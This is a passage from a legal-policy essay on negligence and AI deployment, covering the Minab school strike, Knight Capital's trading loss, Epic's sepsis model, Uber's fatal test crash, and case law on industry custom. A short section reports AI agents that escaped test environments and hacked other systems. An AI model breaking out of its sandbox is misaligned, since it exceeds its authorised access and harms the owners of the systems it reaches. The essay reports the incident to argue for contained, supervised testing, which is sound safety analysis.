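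The armed forces had also cut the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth shrank the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office created at the direction of Congress in late 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office from updating "no-strike lists", the Pentagon's lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. Torpey reports that civilian-harm teams across the department lost roughly 90% of their staff and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody on those teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

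The problems seem to have begun before the cuts. Bryant also said that the no-strike list was well known to be out of date while he worked there, and the analyst's note had gone unread since 2019. KEYT reported an official's account that the failures went back years and involved several layers of potential missteps. The cuts seem to have removed one of the last chances to catch an old error, but nobody can know whether a team of ten would have looked at this particular building.

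#### An unpublished review

The Pentagon had still not released its findings on the Iran school strike by 26 November 2026, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Investigators had submitted them to Central Command in April. Members of Congress demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to EconoTimes. By comparison, the Pentagon took responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

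Everything the public knows about Maven's role therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to a contractor, and from a contractor with an obvious interest in denying that Maven played a part. President Donald Trump has said he does not think the United States carried out the strike, although the inquiry preliminarily found that it did.

#### Did the United States take all feasible precautions?

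Human Rights Watch argued in March that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war, even if nobody had deliberately aimed at a school. The relevant duty, in Article 57, is to do everything feasible to verify a target. In September the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran agreed that the United States had failed in this duty. It added that the failure "went beyond mere negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime.

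Press accounts of the mission's report differ on which crime was at issue. *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Torpey and Jeyaretnam, 2026) describes indiscriminate attacks, meaning attacks not directed at a specific military objective. EconoTimes quotes the offence of making a civilian object the object of an attack. Either way, the mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

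Awareness is the hardest part to prove. The Associated Press quoted an official who said that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. If that is true, an individual officer can argue, like the senior leaders in the Belgrade embassy case, that they relied on wrong information from another agency. A prosecutor could answer that officers knew the data was old, and so knew that some of the buildings might have changed.

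The case against the state is much stronger, because it does not depend on what any one officer knew. Comparing images was clearly practicable, so the strict reading of "feasible" required it. Wolf's reading also required it, since a week of analysts' time is a trivial burden compared with the lives at stake. The United States could reply that checking one building looks easy only in hindsight, because it had thousands to check under pressure to strike quickly. But it chose how quickly to strike, and it had the most time to prepare the targets it hit on the first day.

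Crootof (2026) discusses Minab alongside two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 strike in Kabul. The United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". Neither strike is known to have involved AI, so the problem of unverified targets is older than the software. Maven speeds up targeting, which leaves less time to find out that a record is wrong.

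### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

At Minab, an outdated record stayed in use for years. Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, had left old code on its computers, and on 1 August 2012 the code started running again. The trading software used no machine learning. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, described the events in its 2013 order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

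Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. The firm was adding new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005 the firm moved the part of the router that counted completed trades, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anything turned the old function on again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

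In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. When the market opened, customer orders that reached the eighth server set the switch and started Power Peg. The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks within 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million and survived only because outside investors rescued it within days.

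Nobody at Knight double-checked the installation, and no written procedure required it. A colleague could have done so in a few minutes, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have identified the missed server and averted the loss.

Knight's monitoring and fallback also failed. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named Power Peg and described an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Staff had no written plan for responding to the bad orders, and they tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The old function then ran on all eight servers, which multiplied the bad orders.

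An automatic limit would have stopped the trading whatever the cause. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected unmatched trades, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, a working $2 million limit would have blocked orders after about a second.

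The law already required such limits. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to keep controls that block orders that exceed preset capital or credit thresholds or appear to be erroneous, and to review those controls regularly. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Unlike a claimant in negligence, the SEC had to show only that the controls were inadequate, not that a customer had suffered an injury.

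The Knight case counts against the view that liability alone will make deployers careful enough. The firm bore almost the whole loss itself, so it had about as strong a financial reason to check its code as any court could have given it. Its managers evidently thought such a failure far less likely than it was, despite an earlier warning. In October 2011 a desk at Knight kept using data from a weekend disaster-recovery test when live trading resumed on the Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC faulted Knight for fixing that problem without asking whether other faulty orders could get through. Guerreiro and colleagues' model of over-optimistic developers fits this behaviour well. But the rule requiring controls was already in force and did not prevent the loss, so regulators also have to check whether firms have connected the controls.

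### A sepsis alarm that missed two patients in three

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the United States, offered its customers a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and told customers that its area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, was between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

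Few people outside Epic had checked its claim about the model's accuracy when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63.

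At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts concerned a patient who had or would develop sepsis, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one. The model identified 183 patients whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time, about 7% of all the cases. Catching patients whom staff have overlooked can make an alert valuable despite poor accuracy.

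A hospital could have found most of this out quickly. With 100 sepsis cases, it could estimate the share of cases the model catches to within about nine percentage points, enough to distinguish 33% from the 60% or more that a buyer might hope for. About one stay in 15 involved sepsis, so finding 100 cases would take about 1,500 stays, and Michigan admitted that many patients in less than two weeks. Nobody would have needed to review the records by hand, because the researchers defined sepsis by criteria that a computer could apply. Even at the $50 a record assumed for the triage example, the test would have cost $75,000.

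Epic objected that the researchers had not done the tuning a hospital should do before using the model on real patients. Epic thereby conceded that the model needed local work before anyone could rely on it, which leaves open how many customers had done any. Choosing another threshold would not have helped much either, because the score of 0.63 already describes performance across all thresholds. A lower threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms.

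Part of the problem was the definition of sepsis that Epic had used to train the model. It relied on billing codes and on when clinicians began treatment, so the model could partly learn to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this at Michigan in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they counted only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model scored 0.62. When they also excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis, its score fell close to chance. A deployer testing a warning system should therefore check when the warning arrives as well as whether it is right.

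In 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Training on local data is close to the local validation that careful buyers should have insisted on from the start. However, Cull and colleagues (2023) reported lower sepsis mortality after a South Carolina health system introduced the older tool. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes, such as extra staff training, but staff can get some use out of a poor predictor if it makes them take a second look at patients.

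Wong and colleagues measured the model's errors but did not show that it had harmed anyone. A hospital that stayed as vigilant as usual may have lost only time, but one whose nurses came to treat the absence of an alarm as reassurance would have been worse off. The same misplaced trust may have played a part at Minab.

### A test on a public road

The sepsis study used stored records and put no patient at risk, but Uber tested its self-driving cars on public roads. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a person in the driver's seat, there to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019 in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

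The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, ample time to stop. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before braking so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. The car was still doing 39 miles per hour when it hit her. By a rough calculation, braking hard as soon as the software detected the danger would have cut the speed to below 20.

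Uber relied on the operator to brake in emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked away from the road for about a third of the journey. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. It attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk with drugs in her system and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

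The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking active. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under ten miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to run the two systems together, so the interference was solvable. Uber also had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Watching an hour of video from each operator every week would have been enough to find out who was using a phone.

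The most expensive missing precaution was a second person in the car. Uber had used two until October 2017, when it cut the crew to one. The second person's main job had been to log data, but a colleague would probably have objected to the operator watching television. If that person cost $30 an hour and the cars averaged 25 miles per hour, the precaution cost $1.20 a mile, or $3.6 million over the roughly three million miles the fleet had driven by the time of the crash. American regulators at the time valued a life saved at around $10 million. If one death was typical for that distance, and a second person would have prevented at least 40% of such deaths, the precaution was cost-justified. But a single crash is very weak evidence of how often such crashes happen, and the true rate could easily have been several times lower.

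Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car. Prosecutors brought no charges against the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. As in the Key Largo case, the person who was supposed to watch the system took most of the blame. But the NTSB's findings suggest that deployers should plan for tired or bored operators, a predictable problem that Uber had done little to prepare for.

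### AI agents that got out of their tests

Uber needed road tests to learn how its cars behaved, while protecting the public from those tests. AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, raise the same problem. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. European regulators were reportedly preparing to investigate both companies.

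Because a developer tests an agent partly to find out whether it will do something dangerous, the developer has to plan for that possibility. A test environment is a precaution that can fail, so the developer should test it before putting a capable agent inside. Someone also needs to watch the test and be able to stop it.

Deployers may overlook this because silent running is harmless for a tool that only produces a score. An agent that can send messages, change records or reach the internet still does those things during a silent trial, even if staff never see its final report. A hospital that wants a silent trial of such an agent has to give it a copy of the records and block its access to live systems. The trial will then reveal less about how the agent behaves with real access, so the hospital will probably also need a staged release that adds permissions one at a time.

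### The organisations that had no accident

Each of these investigations began with a known failure or, in the sepsis study, a suspect product. None of them covers organisations that skipped the same checks and came to no harm, so it is impossible to calculate from them how much a check reduces the risk.

Suppose 1,000 firms install new trading software in a year, and 900 of them do so without a second person checking the work. Suppose also that the check is useless, so 1% of firms suffer a large loss with or without it. Investigators would write about ten reports, and about nine would record that no second person had checked the installation. The reports alone could not show whether the check helps, though a reader might well conclude that its absence had caused the losses. Finding out requires comparing the rate of losses among firms that check with the rate among firms that don't.

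Sometimes the mechanism of an accident is so clear that no comparison is needed to explain it. A colleague who looked at Knight's eighth server would have seen that the new code was missing. But an organisation deciding in advance faces a long list of possible checks and doesn't know which one will matter. Investigators, who know what happened, pick out the one that would have worked.

How much this weakens the lesson depends on what the check costs. If a second technician's time costs $200 and the check prevents a $460 million loss, it pays for itself as long as more than one in 2.3 million installations would otherwise lead to such a loss. That is believable without precise accident statistics. The comparison of satellite images at Minab and the two weeks of records at Michigan are almost as easy to defend. A second operator in every test car, or a year-long trial before a hospital uses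 its software, costs far more, and one bad accident can't show that it is worthwhile.

We don't know how many other targets had records as out of date as those for the school in Minab. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first month or so of the war. If 1% of the records were out of date, that would mean about 130 more such sites, and some of those errors may have killed people without journalists noticing. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". An armed force could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of its strikes, including those nobody complained about.

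Aviation partly solves this problem with a confidential system, run by NASA since 1976, through which American pilots and controllers report mistakes that did not end in an accident. The reports are voluntary, so they can't be used to calculate exact rates either, but they let investigators learn about a fault before it kills anyone. Such a system is meant to catch events like Knight's $7.5 million error in 2011, which hardly anyone outside the firm could have learned from.

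## Surveys and the argument over custom: should industry practice set the standard?

Unlike accident reports, surveys also cover organisations that had no accident, so they can show whether skipping a particular check is unusual or common in the industry. This matters in court because a deployer that tested as much as its peers will usually say so in its defence.

### What hospitals test

The best figures come from American hospitals. Since 2023, the American Hospital Association has asked hospitals, in its regular survey of their computer systems, what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on their own patients' data. Nong and co-authors analyzed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Among hospitals that used such models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. Only 44% had evaluated them for bias, for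 example by checking whether errors affect some groups of patients more than others.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used the same survey and found that the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had done so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% also evaluated or monitored their models after introducing them.

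Hospitals that built their own models tested them locally more often than hospitals that took a model from their record-software vendor, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals with higher profit margins and hospitals in larger groups also tested more. The 2024 answers show how wide the gaps are:

| Type of hospital | Evaluated most models for accuracy | Evaluated most models for bias | Monitored most models in use |
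|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Customer of the largest record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The accuracy figure for hospital groups rose by ten percentage points in a year, while the figure for independent hospitals fell from 44% to 41%. Nong worries that hospitals with little money buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. A small rural hospital probably has more reason to run a local check than a large city hospital, because developers often test on patients at large medical centres.

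These percentages may make the industry look more careful than it is. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half answered in 2024. Huang and colleagues found that those that didn't answer were more often small, rural and independent. They gave more weight to similar hospitals that did answer, but hospitals that ignore questionnaires may also be worse at checking software in ways that weighting can't correct. The share of hospitals that didn't know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. Part of that increase may come from a change in how hospitals filled in the form, but a hospital that can't name a model's developer is unlikely to have read the developer's test results.

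The questionnaire also did not define "evaluated". A hospital that compared a model's output with 50 old records and one that used 5,000 could both truthfully answer yes. The answers show how many hospitals did some local testing, but not whether any did enough.

### What the Pentagon's auditors found

The American armed forces say much less about how they test AI, so the best evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Department calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". A central office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, explains that the office's Responsible AI Division has to build trust in AI through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. The division also has to speed up adoption and reduce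 regulatory barriers.

The division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The department had 378 known AI uses, and its officials said the true number was probably higher. If those three people did nothing else, they could spend about two working days a year on each known use. The services are responsible for testing their own systems, and the division is supposed to help them do it well.

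A council of officials from across the department was meant to share what each part had learned, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force, for instance, struggled to get information on other services' practices while building its own oversight structure. The council has since resumed meeting, but GAO warned that it could lapse again because it has no charter. The department agreed to write one and to deal with the staffing problem.

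GAO also asked ten services and agencies about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three didn't know. Six of the ten had identified operational risks. The Air Force complained that it got too little information about the data and algorithms in contractors' proprietary models, and the Marine Corps lacked Responsible AI tools that worked on classified networks. GAO acknowledged that ten cases cannot represent the 378. Still, "don't know" is a poor answer when the question is about monitoring one specific system.

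In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office from 94 staff to about 45, in addition to his cuts to the teams that work on civilian harm. Congress had created the office in the 1980s to test weapons under realistic conditions, after complaints that the Pentagon was buying weapons that didn't work as advertised. Meanwhile the number of systems to test was growing. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May 2026 the department went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in staff or equipment for evaluating them. A presidential memorandum the following month made assurance, which includes checking that AI is reliable, one of its four main aims, but named no office to do the work and directed no money to it.

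### Other companies, and whether a custom exists

Comparable figures for companies are harder to find. McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 for *The State of AI* (2025). Among those whose organisations used generative AI, 27% said staff reviewed all of its output before use, and about as many said staff checked a fifth of it or less. Fewer than one in five said their organisation tracked clear performance measures for these tools. Most of this output was presumably routine, and a company can reasonably check marketing copy less closely than a loan refusal. But respondents in such surveys rarely say how much damage an error could do, so the figures don't show whether companies check more when the stakes are higher.

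In law, a custom is a precaution that organisations of the same kind usually take. American hospitals that use predictive models now have something like a custom of running *some* local check on accuracy, but no settled custom about how many cases to test, what error rate to accept or how often to check again. Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025), in a scientific advisory on AI in heart and stroke care, found considerable variability in local validation, bias checks and monitoring. The Pentagon has written principles, but GAO's findings suggest that its practice is uneven. Most companies seem to have no common practice.

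A custom can form only if organisations learn what others do. In a review of government AI purchases, GAO found that four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, were not prepared to collect lessons such as which testing requirements to put in a contract, because their policies didn't require it. Veterans Affairs runs one of the largest hospital systems in the United States, so it could help establish what careful hospitals do.

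### The tugs without radios

Courts have long had to decide whether a defendant that followed the custom of its trade can still be negligent. The best-known American answer comes from Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the formula for cost-justified precaution. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Other tugs heard the warning in the government's twice-daily radio forecasts and took shelter, but these two had no working radio.

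In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the tugs' owner argued that it had followed the practice of the trade. Hand accepted that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, but ruled that the tugs were unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, because a radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and of obvious value to the barges. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts must make the final decision, he wrote, because some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

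The trial judge had found that carrying a radio was almost universal on tugs along that coast, because captains often brought their own sets. The captains of the two tugs had radios, but these were out of order. The practice looked rare in Hand's opinion because he counted only the sets that owners supplied. Richard Epstein, a law professor who published a history of the case in 1992, thought that Hand could have reached the same result by enforcing the custom. Hand stated a broad principle, but the case is weaker evidence that judges will condemn an industry in which almost nobody takes the precaution.

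### Doctors and the standards of their profession

In most negligence cases custom is one piece of evidence, but courts have traditionally treated it as the standard itself in many medical cases, so that a doctor who did what competent colleagues do was not negligent.

In the United States, the Washington Supreme Court broke with this approach in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling was 32 and had been seeing the same eye doctors for years when they first tested the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed much of her sight. Experts on both sides testified that the profession didn't routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The court, relying partly on *The T.J. Hooper*, held the doctors liable anyway because the test was simple, cheap and harmless, and could have saved Helling's sight.

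The court did not estimate the expense or the number of false alarms its ruling would cause. Suppose a test costs $5 and 2% of healthy young patients get a false alarm. Finding one case would take 25,000 tests, cost $125,000, and lead to about 500 unnecessary follow-up examinations. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but it isn't obvious, and a judge hearing one blind patient's case doesn't see the 500 patients examined unnecessarily. The same problem arises with AI that screens for rare conditions. Washington's legislature passed a law in 1975 to restore the professional standard, but the state's Supreme Court later decided that the law had not overturned *Helling*. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*.

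English law took the opposite approach. In 1954 a psychiatric patient named John Bolam broke both hips during electroconvulsive therapy. The doctor had given no muscle relaxant and had not strapped him down, and doctors at the time disagreed about whether either was wise. Bolam lost his case, *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), after the judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice, even if other doctors opposed it.

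Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords ruled that expert opinion protects a doctor only if it has a logical basis, which includes having weighed the risks against the benefits. Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old, suffered brain damage in hospital after his breathing failed and the doctor on call didn't come when nurses asked for help. She said she wouldn't have put a tube into his airway if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. The judges expected courts to reject expert opinion only rarely, and they did not reject it here, so the claim failed.

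A hospital that buys triage software can't rely on *Bolam* with much confidence, because managers who install it without checking it are making a purchasing decision, not a clinical judgment like a nurse's decision to override it. Even if a court applied *Bolam*, the hospital would need experts who think it responsible to skip local validation. Under *Bolitho*, those experts would have to justify that view even though a widely used sepsis model did much worse at Michigan than its developer had reported, and pointing to the vendor's own testing would be a weak justification.

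American law gives a further reason for doubt about letting industry practice set the standard. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, explain that courts mostly defer to professions that regulate themselves. A bad doctor can lose their licence, so the medical profession has some power to correct its own practices. Computer scientists who build AI don't need a licence, so a court that deferred to their usual practice would be relying on a group that no professional body disciplines.

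### What 107 cases show

Industries often write their customs down as technical standards. Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts respond when a company says it followed one. In a legal database, they found 107 reported cases, covering products from ladders to cars, in which a court seriously discussed an industry standard. Compliance was almost never conclusive, and a violation was seldom enough to prove liability by itself. Courts mostly treated standards as evidence, and the parties argued about what that evidence showed.

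In an electric utility case, a Michigan federal court treated the industry's safety code and the company's own rules as relevant but not binding. Breaking a condition in a government permit had a much stronger effect. In a Georgia case, the judge let jurors consider international safety standards but would not tell them that violating those standards was automatically negligent. The main exceptions came from legislatures, which have sometimes written safe harbours into statutes.

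Pennsylvania goes furthest in the other direction. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a manufacturer in a strict liability case may not cite its compliance with industry standards or government regulations as evidence that a product's design is safe. The judges thought such evidence distracts jurors from the product.

Following standards can help a company avoid punitive damages, because a company that follows the rules is rarely indifferent to safety. The date of a standard also matters. A Mississippi court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what an industry had known in 1974. But a federal appeals court allowed an expert to use a later standard for lifting platforms to show that a safer design had been possible when the manufacturer built the machine. If an AI standard published in 2028 requires three months of silent running, a patient injured in 2026 could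 probably use it to show that hospitals could have done this at the time, but not that careful hospitals were already doing it.

Hurwitz and Lu call their sample small and unsuitable for statistical analysis, and they left out unreported decisions. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns and write a first draft of the survey section, and at one point told it that at least one of its citations was wrong. The lead author revised the draft, but individual case summaries may still need checking. The main finding, however, agrees with what American courts have said since 1932.

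The same pattern appeared in the Key Largo crash case. The judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard that sorts driving systems by how much supervision they need. Tesla used the standard to argue that the driver had to watch the road, but the jury still found the company partly responsible.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Hurwitz and Lu's cases support the weaker claim that a lawyer can use such standards as evidence. The standard Kierans and colleagues discuss most, the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, mainly sets out how to organise risk management. A hospital could therefore follow it carefully and still test an AI system on 300 cases when it needed 3,000.

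### The argument for following custom

People who have used a dangerous technology for decades know a great deal about it that never gets into a textbook or a courtroom. A judge or juror sees one accident and knows how it ended. If 900 careful hospitals out of 1,000 have decided that a certain test isn't worth the nurses' time, a jury that disagrees after a week of testimony may well be wrong.

A standard based on custom also lets people know in advance what is expected of them. A hospital manager can find out this month what other hospitals do, but not what a jury will think in five years. The doctors in *Helling* had no way to learn that they owed young patients a pressure test until a court told them, years after the appointments. Ordinary people seem to find this persuasive, since mock jurors were much less likely to find a defendant negligent when few others would have taken the precaution.

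Epstein's argument relies on bargaining. Suppose a radio costs a tug owner $50 a year and saves the barge owners who hire the tug $200 a year in lost coal. A tug owner who installs a radio can charge $100 more, and both sides gain. Tug owners who refuse will lose business. If most tugs still have no radio after some years, then either radios cost more than they save or something is stopping the two sides from making a deal. Epstein thinks judges should normally assume the first, because the people who pay for the radio and the people who lose the coal have more at stake than the judge and know more about tugs.

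As Epstein recognised, the argument works only when the people at risk are parties to the bargain. A passer-by hit by a tug's loose cable never agreed a price for the risk, so the tug owner has no commercial reason to consider them. Epstein would give custom much less weight in such a case.

This distinction is useful for AI because it separates those who can bargain over testing from those who can't. A hospital can negotiate testing terms in its contract with a software vendor. If the hospital knew that the vendor usually runs 5,000 test cases, and paid a lower price as a result, it has a weak claim to more testing. But the patient in the ambulance took no part in that bargain. Civilians near a military target are even further removed from any bargain with the army that bought the targeting software.

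Even the vendor and the hospital need information to strike a sensible deal. Epstein's barge owner could tell whether a tug had a radio by looking for an aerial. A hospital cannot see how well a vendor tested a model, and after 28 December 2026 it can no longer count on federal rules to make the vendor disclose its testing. Until hospitals routinely demand test results in their contracts, the fact that a testing practice is common among vendors is poor evidence that buyers thought it good enough.

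### The argument against

Hurwitz and Lu point out that custom deserves respect mainly because it reflects what many people have learned over time, and the practices of a young industry are too new to reflect much. AI developers also replace their models every few months, so much of what a hospital learned about one version may not apply to the next.

The early history of X-rays shows that courts don't have to wait for a profession to settle its practice. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated the technique in 1895, and many doctors regarded it as a toy. American courts began admitting X-ray images as evidence in 1897, because jurors who couldn't see the bone had to rely on worse evidence. Taking X-rays became standard practice soon after, once surgeons learned that an image could protect them from a lawsuit.

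Organisations that compete on price or have tight budgets can all test too little. In the earlier triage example, testing was cost-justified up to about 2,900 cases, but a hospital that expected to pay for only one injury in ten would stop near 1,700. If every hospital reasons this way, 1,700 cases becomes the custom. Each hospital saves $60,000 on testing and exposes its patients to about $240,000 more in expected harm. The hospitals may have judged their own finances correctly, so their agreement isn't evidence that 1,700 cases is enough.

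A court that treated custom as conclusive would make this worse. Suppose a hospital that tests 1,700 cases can never lose a lawsuit over testing, but one that tests 1,600 can. Every hospital then has a strong legal reason to test 1,700 cases and no legal reason to test more. The same would be true if the custom were 500 cases or 5,000. The rule would keep testing at whatever level was already customary, and a hospital would exceed that level only because its staff cared about patients or feared bad publicity.

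Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein raise a different objection in *Torts and Innovation* (2008). They argue that when courts measure care by custom, they in effect tax people who try something new and subsidise people who copy. For example, a hospital might skip the usual check against old records and instead plant known errors among live cases to see whether nurses catch them. This may be a better test, but if a patient is hurt, the patient's lawyer can point out that nearly every other hospital did the usual check. A hospital that did only the usual check has an easier defence, even if its test was worse, so hospital lawyers will prefer the familiar test.

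Their objection applies even under Hand's more flexible rule, because jurors give custom a lot of weight even when they are free to ignore it. A hospital that tries something new can protect itself by also doing the customary check, but then it pays for both.

None of this shows that judges or juries would choose better precautions than the industry does, and *Helling* is a reason to doubt that they would. The conditions in *The T.J. Hooper* provide some protection against poor choices. Hand faulted tug owners for lacking a radio that was on sale, worked well and cost little, when other tugs were already using it and the danger was well known. A court that overrides custom only when most of those conditions hold will seldom surprise a careful organisation.

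Checking software against old records meets all of the conditions, and most large hospital groups already do it. A hospital that skipped this check would have difficulty defending itself under either rule. Running software silently for three months is a closer case. Hospitals know how to do it, but it costs more and delays any benefit. No survey shows that most hospitals do it, so a court would have to estimate the risk instead of relying on common practice.

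### Custom as a floor

A common compromise treats custom as a minimum. An organisation that does less than its peers must explain why, while one that does as much has some evidence of care but can still be found negligent. American law is already close to this. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a New York tenant was badly cut when the ordinary glass in his shower door broke. Landlords had been fitting safety glass for years. The state's highest court let the jury consider this custom as strong evidence against the landlord, but the jury still had to decide whether the custom was reasonable.

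The floor gives hospitals some notice without letting them set their own limits. It also avoids the main fault of treating custom as conclusive, because a hospital that stops at the usual 1,700 cases could still lose in court. The compromise works well for a common, cheap precaution such as a local accuracy check.

Industry practice is harder to use as the standard where no custom exists. If a court simply counted hospitals, checking for bias would have become part of the minimum standard between 2023 and 2024, when the share doing it passed half. Passing that mark did not itself make patients safer. A hospital serving mostly elderly patients had good reason to check how its software treats them even when few others did. When survey figures are near the middle, as they usually are for AI, a court therefore has to use Hand's formula or something like it.

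Small hospitals pose a second problem. Only 41% of independent hospitals evaluate most of their models for accuracy, so an independent hospital could argue that its peers don't test. American courts once judged doctors by the practice of their own district, partly to protect country doctors, but many have since abandoned that rule. In *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985), Mississippi's Supreme Court held doctors to a national standard of skill while allowing for differences in the equipment and staff available to them. Under the same approach, a small hospital wouldn't have to run the large silent trial that a university hospital can afford, but it should either get results from a similar hospital that has tested the same product or not use the product.

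If they couldn't do either, a strict floor might keep useful software out of the places with the worst staff shortages, and rural patients would keep waiting in crowded emergency departments. That risk is a good reason for developers and hospital groups to share test results, but it does little to justify letting a hospital use software that nobody has tested on patients like its own.

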